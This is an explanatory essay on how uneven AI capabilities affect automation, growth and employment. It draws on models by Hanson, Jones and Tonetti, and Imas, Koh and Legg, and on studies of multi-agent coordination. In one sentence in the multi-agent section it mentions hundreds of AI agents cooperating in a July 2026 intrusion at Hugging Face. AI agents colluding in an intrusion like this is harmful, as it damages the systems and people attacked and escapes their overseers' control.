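The acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times more efficient cuts total computing to 55 percent of the original, and making it 100 times more efficient cuts it only to 50.5 percent. Further progress then depends on someone improving the other process.

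Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps with the harvest by picking the low-hanging apples. METR tested a similar situation using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that people had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and that each further percent cost very roughly $2,500 in labour. METR gave six models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 to spend, enough for about four percent at the human rate. The models made only small contributions, even though a computer could score every attempt.

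Research judgement may be improving, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. They also describe how narrow progress might spread if a system trying only to raise benchmark scores discovered a way for models to learn from a few examples and keep learning during use. That would fix the models' weakness in memory, probably the most important reverse salient. The automated-research argument can therefore hold even if AI isn't good at everything first, but only if a narrow AI researcher can make at least one discovery of this kind.

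### What would tell the forecasts apart

Both forecasts predict rising scores, so higher scores alone won't show which is right. The forecasts differ on whether the weak skills will improve faster than the strong ones. Suppose the time horizon for visual computer use is a sixty-fourth of the horizon for software, which is within METR's range for 2025 models, and both double every four months. In two years, after six doublings, models will be as good at computer use as they are at software now, but the gap will still be 64-fold. If the horizon for computer use doubles every three months instead, it will reach today's software level in 18 months and catch up with software in six years. An employer who needs only today's software level would hardly notice the six-month difference, but a forecaster should distinguish the two cases because the gap closes only in the second.

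New benchmarks are biased evidence because their designers look for tasks that current models fail. A better test would draw a large random sample of tasks from real jobs, before seeing any results, and follow the tenth that models do worst over several generations. If that tenth catches up with the median, the profile is evening out. If different tasks keep taking its place and the gap to the median stays the same, Toner is right that the unevenness persists.

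Progress on work that can't be scored automatically would be especially informative. Models could not yet usefully design AI evaluations for METR, for example. If they become good at such work soon after they become good at related engineering, without training aimed at it, skill is spreading beyond what developers can score. It would be even stronger evidence if a model made fewer mistakes on its hundredth day in a job than on its first, with nobody retraining it or writing notes for it, because it could fill many small gaps in its skills by itself.

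The key measure for automated research is the productivity gain from each additional point of capability. A gain well above 15 percent would be evidence for an acceleration, but it would be evidence that the profile will even out only if models also began improving faster in places like the chemist's lab and the university finance office.

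## Replacing workers job by job or all at once

How quickly machines replace people depends partly on how much the machines' abilities vary from job to job. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, written long before there were useful language models, analyses this. It includes one model in which machines become worth using in every job at once, which fits brain emulations, and another in which machines take over one kind of job after another, which fits language models much better.

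### One price for every job

The sudden version starts from a standard equation for an economy's output *Y*:

*Y* = *A* · *L*^*α* · *K*^*β* · *M*^*γ*

Here *L* is labour, which is again the sum *H* + *U* of human and machine labour. The other inputs are ordinary computers, *M*, and all other capital, *K* (including people's education), while *A* is the general level of technology. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when its input rises by 1 percent. Hanson sets *α* to 0.25, *β* to 0.5 and *γ* to 0.02.

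Investors can buy ordinary computers, which make human workers more productive, or machine workers, which compete with human workers. Either purchase has to earn enough each year to cover the interest on its price and the fall in its resale value. While wages are too low for a machine worker to earn that much, nobody builds any, and wages rise with output per person. But computers keep getting cheaper, and eventually the wage is high enough to cover a machine worker's yearly cost. Investors then want machine workers for every job at once, because the wage and the price of a machine worker are the same in every job. From then on, competition ties the wage to the price of computers, so if that price halves every two years, the wage does too.

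The economy's growth rate in this model is

*g* = (*g*_A + *α′* · *g*_H + *γ′* · *p*)/(1 − *β* − *γ′*)

where *g*_A is the growth of general technology (1 percent a year), *g*_H is the growth of the human population (1.5 percent) and *p* is the rate at which computer prices fall. Halving every two years makes *p* about 35 percent a year, compounded continuously. The exponent *α′* belongs to work that only people do, and *γ′* to everything that computers do. When machine workers arrive, computers take over some or all of labour's exponent.

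| | No machine workers | Machine workers in every job | Some jobs only for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *α′* (people) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |
| *γ′* (computers) | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Growth per year | 4.3% | 45% | 31% |
| Time for output to double | 16 years | 18 months | 27 months |

Growth rises tenfold for two reasons. Rapidly falling computer prices now make all labour cheaper, whereas before they affected only 2 percent of the economy's inputs. The economy can also spend its output on making more machine workers, which it can't do with human workers. The number of machine workers grows even faster than output, so output per worker falls.

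The last column covers jobs that customers want a human to do, perhaps because a real waiter gives them more status than an imitation. These jobs slow growth only moderately, and they reverse the effect on wages. As long as these jobs keep a fixed share of spending, the people who do them share in the growth of the whole economy, and their wages rise by almost 30 percent a year.

Hanson also tries a version in which technology improves with experience, so that faster growth brings faster progress. Reducing *α′* from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. A result that changes this much when machines take over 4% of labour's share is a poor forecast. Hanson relies on the version with steady technological progress because he wants conservative estimates. That version still leaves out some delays, since it assumes that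 firms can make any amount of capital instantly and that capital never wears out.

As evidence that such growth is possible, he cites a projection he made in 1998 from past growth rates. Its median estimate was that world output would start doubling every year or two around 2025, which didn't happen. The projection wasn't based on this model, so its failure doesn't show what cheap ems would do.

### The border job

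In the gradual version, Hanson arranges all jobs along a line from 0 to 1, from the lowest *human advantage* to the highest. The human advantage *a*(*θ*) is a person's productivity at job *θ* divided by a machine's. The contributions of all the jobs multiply together, so doing one job better makes every other job more valuable. A machine therefore substitutes for the person whose job it takes and complements everyone working in other jobs.

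If a person costs five times as much as a machine, an employer will use machines wherever people are less than five times as productive. At the *border job* *b*, the two are equally worthwhile, which means that

human wage = *a*(*b*) × machine's earnings

Machines do every job below the border and people do every job above it. Because each job attracts the same total spending in this model, machines as a group earn *b*/(1 − *b*) times as much as people as a group. A single machine earns 1/*a*(*b*) times as much as a person. The ratio of machine labour to human labour must therefore be

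*M*/*H* = *a*(*b*) · *b*/(1 − *b*)

For example, if machines do half the jobs and people are five times as productive as machines at the border job, the economy uses five units of machine labour for every unit of human labour.

In the wage equation, cheaper machines lower wages directly, but they also raise them by moving the border towards jobs in which people have a larger advantage. Wages rise as long as the second effect is stronger. If the human advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices. If it increases without limit, and steeply enough towards the end of the line, wages could keep rising.

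A brain emulation, or em, has the same abilities as a person, so the human advantage is the same in every job that an em can do. People who lose one of these jobs to ems therefore can't move to another where they have a greater advantage.

### How the spread sets the pace

In one of Hanson's numerical examples, the human advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile job as at the 25th, computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows by an average of 22 percent a year. Machines then go from doing 25 percent of jobs to 75 percent in four years.

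Other values of the *spread* *R*, the ratio between the human advantages at those two jobs, follow from the same equations. The human wage is proportional to (1 − *b*) times output per person, and also to *a*(*b*) times the price of computers. So *a*(*b*)/(1 − *b*) has to rise in step with output per person divided by the price of computers. As the border moves from 25 to 75 percent, *a*(*b*) rises by a factor of *R* and 1/(1 − *b*) triples. The time required is

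*T* = ln(3*R*)/(½ ln 2 + ln 1.22)

Hanson's paper contains only the threefold case. The general formula, the other rows and the wage column below extend his arithmetic.

| Spread *R* | Years for machines to go from 25% to 75% of jobs | Human wage at the end (100 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 50 |
| 3 | 4.03 | 74 |
| 30 | 8.25 | 172 |
| 1,000 | 14.68 | 617 |

A spread of 1 is the em case. There is no border job, so machines go from doing a quarter of the labour in the whole economy to doing three-quarters over the two years.

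Unevenness delays the transition surprisingly little. The time it takes grows with the logarithm of the spread, so making the spread ten times larger adds only about four years. The spread affects wages much more. As automation goes from 25 to 75 percent of jobs, wages halve if the spread is 1 but rise sixfold if it is 1,000, because the larger spread gives the economy much longer to grow before people's share of jobs falls by two-thirds.

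These figures are based on income growing 22 percent a year whatever the spread, but faster automation would cause faster growth. If growth responds to automation, with the exponents from the simple model and a human advantage that rises by the same percentage from each job to the next, the em transition takes 1.4 years instead of 2.0. With a spread of 1,000, the transition takes 15.4 years instead of 14.7. Holding growth fixed therefore understates the difference between ems and uneven machines. The assumed 22 percent growth also explains the rising wages in the table. If output per person grew only 2 percent a year, the transition would take about 12 years with a spread of 30, and wages would fall in all four cases.

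The formula also keeps each job's human advantage constant, so machines take over more jobs only because they get cheaper and people get richer. Better software lowers the human advantage, and Hanson notes that his equations still hold if *a*(*θ*) changes over time. The length of the transition then depends on the advantage at the 25th percentile job when the transition starts and at the 75th percentile job when machines reach it. Suppose the second is 30 times the first at the start, but an improvement in memory cuts it to three times before machines reach that job. The transition then takes four years instead of eight. Removing a reverse salient that holds machines back in many jobs could have this effect, while making machines better at jobs they already do would not directly move the border between human and machine jobs.

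For language models, falling prices may matter less than this kind of improvement. If a model can't do a job at all, the human advantage in that job is infinite, and cheaper computing can't overcome it. Until the model can do the 75th percentile job, the formula gives no finite time. Time horizons can't replace a measurement of the spread, because a model whose horizon is a hundredth as long in one field as in another isn't necessarily a hundredth as productive there.

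Hanson's more detailed version assumes that people's advantage over machines is greatest in the jobs that depend most on intelligence, because people have better general knowledge and mental skills to build on. Language models have reversed part of this order, since they are better at mathematics than at plumbing. The formula for *T* would be the same in either order, but different people would lose their jobs first.

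### Asphalt, gravel and people

In a later blog post, Hanson applies similar reasoning to technologies in general. He argues that an old technology stays in wide use when the new one's average advantage is small relative to how much that advantage varies. Asphalt has almost completely replaced gravel on busy roads, measured by distance driven. Cars, trains and planes have taken over much of transport, but people still walk because walking is best for many short trips.

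Variation across jobs can strongly affect how many of them a machine does more cost-effectively than people. Suppose a new machine is typically four times as cost-effective as a person, and the logarithm of its advantage follows a normal distribution across jobs. If one standard deviation is a factor of 1.5, the machine is more cost-effective in more than 99.9 percent of jobs. If it is a factor of 10, people are still more cost-effective in 27 percent of them. The spread, *R*, is about 1.7 in the first case and 22 in the second.

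Hanson thinks mental work is extremely varied, and so are the programs that might do it. This suggests that people would keep many jobs long after computers did most mental work. But computer hardware improves quickly and brains don't, and this advantage is much the same in every job. He accepts that the hardware advantage might eventually outweigh the variety of software, so that people quickly lose nearly all their jobs.

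Ems would have the hardware advantage without the variation in skill, so he calls them an "all-or-nothing tech". An em is either too expensive to hire for almost any mental job or cheap enough to hire for nearly all of them. He therefore expects ems to displace most people over a short period, and other software to improve gradually.

His case for gradual software also assumes that no single team will suddenly invent a system that does nearly all mental tasks better than anything else. So far this has partly held up, because several companies sell language models of similar ability. But one general method now covers a far wider range of mental work than we would expect if software advanced by slowly accumulating separate tools. Language models seem to lie between his two cases, because their skills improve from a common source but still differ greatly in level.

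### What happens if ems come second

Ems would have to compete with whatever software had already taken people's jobs. Hanson predicts that they would take many of those jobs from the software, because they would soon be much cheaper than people and have the same skills. A firm that replaced a clerk with mediocre software because the clerk was expensive might prefer an em of that clerk at a tenth of the wage.

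The border-job model gives a rough idea of how far this could go. Suppose software does half of all jobs, the spread is 30, and the human advantage again rises by the same percentage from each job to the next. An em that costs a tenth as much as a person can beat the software in jobs where the human advantage is only a tenth of what it is at the border. Software's share of jobs would then fall from 50 percent to about 16 percent. With a spread of 3, ems would win back nearly every job, because software would have a large enough lead in hardly any of them.

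Biological people would not regain the jobs that software had taken, and they would lose their remaining jobs to ems, which would be cheaper there too. Hanson then expects ems and other software to divide up mental work for a long time, with each keeping the tasks that suit it. Both would run on the same hardware, so software would no longer have a hardware advantage over brains.

He argues that this makes his em scenario robust to earlier progress in AI, and that much of it would apply even if ems earned only 10 percent of world income at first. He had put the chance that *The Age of Em* will be a useful guide at 5 percent or more, and in the post he raises it to 80 percent. That confidence depends on software remaining worse than brains at some important jobs until ems arrive. Language models have remained uneven, which supports this assumption, although the speed at which particular gaps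 have closed counts against it.

### Weak links

Hanson's gradual model assumes that each job always attracts the same share of spending, and this strongly affects its results. When the output of one job gets cheaper, customers therefore buy proportionately more of it, so the *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, is 1. This elasticity measures how readily buyers replace one thing with another when their relative prices change. If it is below 1, cheap output in one job is a poor replacement for scarce output in another, just as free architectural drawings don't help much if there are no electricians.

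Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use an elasticity below 1 and call the result a "weak link" production function, because the scarcest tasks limit the output of the whole economy. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. People end up doing almost none of the tasks, but labour still earns about two-thirds of national income. As machine-made goods get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, which offsets machines doing more of the tasks. The economist William Baumol described the same pattern in 1967 as a "cost disease", in which industries that become more productive shrink as a share of the economy and those that are hard to improve grow.

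Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much an economy would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some of its tasks. If those tasks account for a share *s* of income, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they value at a third of GDP. They calculate that GDP would rise by 18 percent if the elasticity is 0.3, 50 percent if it is 0.5, and 238 percent if it is 0.75. At an elasticity of 1, the gain would be infinite.

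The elasticity between tasks deserves more attention than the exact capabilities of the machines. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, partly because estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model the elasticity between tasks has to be lower than that between capital and labour. They also point out that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent while computing power increased enormously, as one would expect if more computing is a poor substitute for other things. But all this evidence comes from economies in which people did most of the thinking, and the elasticity might be different once AI can redesign the work.

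They also attribute much of past productivity growth to automation. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the American private sector would have lost at least 87 percent of its subsequent productivity growth, because weak links would soon have limited the gains from better machines on the same tasks. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different years, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, so the history is much less certain than the 87 percent figure implies.

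### Five percent of the work

The two approaches differ most clearly when machines never take over a small amount of the work. In Hanson's variant with human-only jobs, human labor keeps an exponent of 0.05 and output still doubles every 27 months. In one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, machines become infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks but can't do the other 5 percent. With their elasticity of 0.3, output rises to about 3.6 times its original level. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a percent a year.

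Which result is more plausible depends on what the remaining people do. Factories can keep doubling without waiters in expensive restaurants, but if the remaining people are the only electricians who can wire the factories, their labor limits growth. A permanent shortage is also less likely when the remaining work is valuable, because anyone who automates it will make a lot of money.

Ems with good bodies would remove every such shortage at once, since they could do whatever people can do. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, this is full automation, which leads to explosive growth. Without good bodies, Jones and Tonetti's figure for cognitive work would be a better guide, and even a billion brilliant ems doing office work might produce a surprisingly modest gain until they found a way to do physical work.

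A weak link can also protect someone's wage. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of radiologists, who do much more than read scans. AI that takes over three-quarters of a radiologist's tasks can raise the value of the rest, and with it the radiologist's pay. A driver whose whole job is driving has no such protection from a self-driving car. An em would threaten both workers' wages, because it could also do the rest of the radiologist's job.

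### Slow explosions

Automation might still remove the weak links faster over time. Jones and Tonetti model this feedback by letting machines help produce new ideas, which then make more automation possible. They run the model with two sets of assumptions.

If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth rises from about 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is then 13 percent higher than without the acceleration. Whether machines can eventually do every task makes almost no difference for the next 75 years, because automating the last tasks is still far off.

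If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth is close to 10 percent by 2040. Newer figures that Jones presented in May 2026 put it at 13 percent. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The model produces this result, which isn't meant literally, because nothing in it limits growth once every essential task is automated. Jones concludes that growth could explode, but slowly, and compares the process with the development of self-driving cars, which has taken more than 20 years since a robot race in 2005.

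Jones makes the same point more cautiously in his published essay, arguing that growth will speed up substantially only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts this reasoning and reaches the conclusion stated in its title, even though Jones expects AI's capabilities to keep growing very rapidly.

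### Why others expect faster growth

Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti's model contains very little specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself.

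Coey suggests adding digital workers as a third way to do each task, beside people and ordinary machines. Investors could add digital workers much faster than the human population grows. This is very close to Hanson's *L* = *H* + *U* and has the same limitation. Enough digital workers can relieve any shortage if they have some productivity at every task, but if their productivity at an essential task is zero, even a billion of them contribute nothing to it. Ems would have some productivity at every mental task, but language models may not. Coey offers these ideas as suggestions for better models and admits that building one is much harder.

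Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much more of the framework but disputes the dates. The post predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because robots will be able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person around the end of this decade. Weak links such as energy would remain, but most would no longer be human labour. On this view, the elasticity hardly matters once machines can increase the supply of whatever is scarce.

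The forecast depends on robots improving as quickly as software has. Bayesian Investor cites METR's rising time horizons and claims that the pattern extends to physical tasks, and that the main obstacles there are now ordinary hardware engineering. This is the weakest step in the argument, because METR's time horizons were far shorter for making coffee than for software, and a trend measured in one field is an unreliable guide to the other. But Bayesian Investor makes a good point that some weak links would not hold back industrial growth. Jones and Tonetti list caring for a confused patient at night and playing professional sport among the tasks that may need people for decades, and an economy could build many factories and power stations without either.

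*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds on Moravec's observation about perception and movement to examine when physical work would remain a bottleneck. It uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition, under which a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the supply of that task, or the value of a little more of it, also grows without limit. If computing power has a ceiling, people may keep physical jobs because automating them costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, tasks that are merely expensive to automate are eventually automated, and people keep physical jobs only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price.

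In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines that do a task produce data that help to improve them and to automate other tasks. If the tasks are well enough connected, machines eventually do all of them and growth explodes in finite time, even when tasks are strong complements. Before that, there can be a long period in which a few fields are almost fully automated while people still do most of the work elsewhere, because data from the leading fields are of little use in the rest. Whether real tasks are connected enough for full automation is an empirical question. For example, data about programming may never help a robot to wire a house.

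*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough. So bottlenecks don't by themselves rule out very fast growth. The disagreement is mostly about how soon machines will be able to do the last essential tasks.

One of those tasks may be checking the machines. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI carries out 99 percent of the work, the essential human oversight in the remaining 1 percent will hold back growth. This is a serious problem for language models, whose mistakes often occur where a person wouldn't look for them. Checking should be easier with ems, because an employer could copy an inspector it already trusts as many times as needed.

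## Firms staffed by copies with the same weaknesses

Hanson's border-job model compares a person with a machine at one job at a time. But most people work in organisations, where a colleague can usually do the tasks they are bad at. For example, a programmer who writes poor manuals works with a technical writer. So a machine that is better than every individual employee may still be worse than the team.

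In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg, all at Google DeepMind, build an economic model of how shared weaknesses affect firms. People's weaknesses differ, so a firm can hire people who cover for each other. Copies of one language model all have the same weaknesses, so adding more copies doesn't cover for them. The researchers stress that their results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

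### A coder, a writer and a language model

In their main example, firms need both coding and writing. A firm's skill at each is the average of its workers' skills, *y*₁ and *y*₂, and its *competence* is the harmonic mean of the two:

*L* = 2/(1/*y*₁ + 1/*y*₂)

The harmonic mean is never more than twice the lower number, so a firm that writes badly gains little from coding well. Bad writing holds back the firm just as a weak-link task holds back a whole economy.

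A coder with skills (9, 1) has a competence of 1.8 alone, and so does a writer with skills (1, 9). A group with equal numbers of coders and writers has average skills of (5, 5) and a competence of 5, which is almost three times as high, even though no individual's skills have improved.

Now suppose a language model starts with the coder's skills. The next table extends the paper's arithmetic to such a model.

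| Team | Average skills | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model | (9, 1) | 1.8 |
| Copies, after coding improves to 20 | (20, 1) | 1.9 |
| Copies, after writing improves to 2 instead | (9, 2) | 3.3 |
| Copies with coding at 20, and as many human writers | (10.5, 5) | 6.8 |

More than doubling the model's coding skill, which is already its best, barely helps a firm that employs only copies of it. The same improvement raises the competence of a firm that also employs human writers from 5 to 6.8. Even infinitely good coding would raise the copies-only firm's competence only to 2, and that firm would gain far more from one extra point of writing skill.

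Averaging skills is an odd way to describe a team, since a sensible manager would give the coding to the coder and the writing to the writer. Imas and colleagues also consider firms that assign workers the tasks that suit them. If workers divide their time between tasks and the harmonic mean is applied to their output, a coder working alone produces at most 1.125, while a coder and a writer who specialise produce 4.5 each. Teamwork then quadruples output per person, so averaging skills probably understates the gain from teamwork.

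A thousand ems of the coder would all share the coder's weaknesses, so their competence would still be 1.8. But the makers can scan the writer too, and equal numbers of the two ems form the balanced team, which has a competence of 5 without any humans. Anyone with enough hardware can then run another such team. By contrast, a firm whose language model writes badly has to compete with other firms for a limited number of human writers, which keeps the writers' wages up.

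### How large a firm can grow

In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase asked why, if teams are so useful, one firm doesn't employ everybody. The usual answer is that large organisations become hard to run. People spend more time in meetings, details get lost when work passes from one person to another, and departments start to pursue their own goals.

Imas and colleagues represent this with a separate ability called *coordination*, the ability to work productively with other agents. It sets how large a firm can grow before its output per worker falls. In their example, a firm with *m* workers and average coordination *ȳ*\* produces, per worker,

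*L* · *e*^(*φm*/(1 + *m*)) · (1 + *m*)^*ȳ*\* / (1 + *m*)

The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. Its strength is *φ*, which they set to 1.75. The next term is what workers gain by building on what their colleagues have done, and dividing by 1 + *m* represents attention spread over more and more people. As long as *ȳ*\* is below 1, output per worker is highest at a size of

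*m*\* = *φ*/(1 − *ȳ*\*) − 1

Under this formula, only better coordination makes it worthwhile for a firm to grow. Competence doesn't appear in the formula because better coding or writing makes the firm more productive at every size.

The human specialists have a coordination of 0.75, so their best firm size is six. Twelve of them produce 165 units in two firms of six but 159 in one firm of twelve.

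| Coordination | Best firm size | Output per worker, if competence is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 22.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 |
| Above 1 | No limit | Grows with the firm |

Above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. In a very large market, a single AI firm makes almost everything, because no smaller firm can match its costs. In a small market, the AI firm runs out of customers before it gets big enough, so human firms can survive beside it. Imas and colleagues expect regulation, competition between AI providers and limited capacity to prevent one firm from literally making almost everything.

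People have limited attention, know things they can't easily explain and have careers to think about. Copies of a language model may avoid some of these limits, because they can pass each other complete files and working notes and can all pursue the same goal. Ems would inherit the limited attention, but a firm that needed another em on a project could copy one who already knew it, so nobody would have to explain it. Ems might therefore coordinate better than people, though this alone is no reason to expect them to pass 1.

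The example also includes two human *coordinators*, with skills of only (1, 1) but a coordination of 0.97. A coordinator would earn 0.70 working alone, less than anyone else, but earns 2.41 in a team of specialists. Any test of individual skill would rank them last, and tests of a single AI may likewise fail to measure what it would add to a team.

But an em firm in this example wouldn't copy the coordinators. A team of seven that includes one coordinator produces 13.0 per member, while a balanced team of six specialists produces 13.8. Human firms employ coordinators because they run out of specialists to hire, but an em firm can always copy more.

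### Do language models work well together?

Current models seem to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that a team's output grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. This power corresponds to coordination in Imas and colleagues' formula. Ten times as many agents would produce only three to five times as much, although they note that a team also finishes sooner, which the estimate leaves out. They also cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who attributes less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to agents working together and says that agents trained as a team easily fall into working independently.

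The evidence on how teams of language models fail is weaker. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven open-source systems in which several agents shared a task, and found failure rates of 41 to 87 percent. But they attributed only 32 percent of the failures to misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring what another had reported, compared with 44 percent to the system's design and 24 percent to poor checking. Most of the systems ran on GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models. A team's failure rate is also weak evidence about coordination unless a lone agent would have done better.

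A controlled comparison is more useful. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total computing, and tested 260 combinations of model, task and type of team. The effect of teamwork depended heavily on the task:

- On planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, every type of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent.
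- On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 81 percent better.
- When a single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time, adding agents usually made the results worse.

Imas and colleagues cite the losses on planning, but the gain on financial analysis is just as relevant to what a firm could do. The experiment also doesn't directly measure their coordination parameter, because each team member got only a share of the computing that a lone agent had, whereas a firm in their model pays for every extra copy. They recommend new tests that vary the number of copies while giving each copy a fixed amount of computing.

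Other research also finds that teams of agents often add little. *ToMAS* (2026) reports that a simpler system generally beats a team for the same cost. Having one model try a task several times and keeping the best attempt often works just as well. Assigning roles reduces some failures, but agents still lose track of what the others know and intend.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two such failures by agents estimating probabilities. In one, the agents criticised each other's answers until the minority that had been right gave way. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence.

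Both failures also occur in human committees. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that such failures are versions of problems that every organisation has to solve. It sorts a catalogue of failures from 1,642 recorded runs almost perfectly into problems that researchers already knew from human organisations. If this is right, firms of ems would have these problems too, and would need managers, procedures and audits as firms of people do.

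It also means that the same models can coordinate well or badly depending on how they are organised. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, agents that worked independently multiplied errors 17.2 times, but central checking reduced this to 4.4 times with the same models. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) similarly adapts the structure of a team of agents in a physical environment to their abilities and to how the parts of the task depend on each other. A better way of organising agents could therefore improve coordination suddenly, without a new model. Agents that work badly together on assigned tasks can also still cooperate on others, as hundreds did in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

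### Gradual and sudden replacement

In this model, people can keep their jobs long after AI surpasses them individually. In the example with fourteen people, an AI with the average person's competence and coordination puts no one out of work, but its extra output lowers prices and cuts specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90. When the AI's skills reach 12, compared with 9 for the best human, all fourteen people still have jobs, but specialists earn 0.39.

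People keep working in these firms partly because they have no good alternative. A person who stays out gets the equivalent of 0.25, while running one copy of the AI costs 1. To study job losses, Imas and colleagues raise the value of the alternative to 1, so the lowest wage people will accept equals the cost of running a copy. They then improve the AI in two ways.

**Replacement within firms.** The AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while both its skills rise from 3 to 3.4. A mixed firm of about 11 workers starts with 4.6 human specialists (the model allows fractions of people). 2.4 remain when the AI's skills reach 3.15, and none remain at about 3.30. By the start of this path, human-only firms have already disappeared from this market, and the 4.6 specialists are the only ones of the original twelve who still have jobs.

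**Replacement between firms.** The AI's skills stay at 4 while its coordination rises from 0.80 to 1.04. All twelve specialists have jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, and then all twelve lose them. Human teams are still more competent, at 5 against 4. But an AI firm can now grow to about 11 copies, while a human firm has six people, and the larger size makes its products slightly cheaper. Human wages have already fallen from 1.14 to 1 and can't fall further, so the human firms close.

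The sudden loss happens well below the coordination threshold of 1, so it doesn't require a giant firm. The loss is abrupt partly because every specialist has the same alternative to working. If some people were willing to work for less than others, their firms would last longer and the losses would be spread out.

If mixed firms produce more per worker than the average of human-only and AI-only firms, employers combine people and AI and change the proportions gradually. If mixed firms produce less, people and AI work in separate firms, and the human-only firms can all become uncompetitive at once.

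Differences in skill favour mixing people and AIs in the same firm. For example, people with skills (2, 1) and an AI with skills (1, 2) have a competence of 1.33 separately and 1.5 together. But if one group coordinates much less well, this favours separate firms, because adding poor coordinators to a large firm slows everyone down. As an AI's coordination improves, the advantage can shift from mixed firms to separate ones, so employment might fall slowly for a while before it collapses.

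### What an uneven AI changes

The AI in both displacement paths is equally good at coding and writing, so neither path shows what happens with a jagged AI. We can work that out with the same formula. Suppose a model's coding skill is 20 and its writing skill improves from 1, while human writers stay at (1, 9). Suppose also that copies and people cost the same and coordinate equally well, and that there are enough writers for every firm.

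| Model's writing skill | Competence of copies alone | Competence of best mixed team | Human writers' share of that team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 59% |
| 3 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 49% |
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 33% |
| 6 | 9.2 | 9.4 | 18% |
| 6.8 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0% |

This supports the view that an uneven AI replaces people gradually, but the writers' share falls faster as the model improves. The model's first two points of improvement in writing reduce the share by 10 percentage points, and the last 0.8 points reduce it by 18. The writers also lose their last jobs while they are still much better at writing than the model, because replacing a writer with a copy also gives the firm more coding.

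Human coders do much worse. Their skills are (9, 1), so they share the model's weakness and can't make up for it. Once the model's coding skill passes 9, a firm gains by replacing every coder who costs as much as a copy. An uneven AI can therefore replace one group gradually and another suddenly, even within the same firm. Gradual replacement gives people who are strong where the model is weak time to adjust, which people who share the model's strengths may not have.

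Unevenness also makes it harder for AI-only firms to win through better coordination. Copies with skills (20, 1) produce at most 11.0 each while their coordination is below 1, compared with 13.8 for people in a balanced team. With a coordination of 1.05, a firm would need about 127 copies to match the human team's output per worker, and it would have to sell about 1,750 units, but customers in the smaller of the paper's two markets want at most 200. Even in a large market, a firm that filled 30 percent of its jobs with human writers would produce almost twice as much per worker as the human team.

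In this model, unevenness slows replacement only for workers who cover the AI's gaps, and only while those gaps last. An AI with no serious gap can displace people suddenly after a small improvement in coordination that tests of individual skill would not detect.

### Covering the gaps with other models

The model has only one type of AI, but firms could combine an AI that codes at 20 and writes at 1 with another that writes at 20 and codes at 1. Together they would have a competence of 10.5, far above any human team in the example, and would need no human writer.

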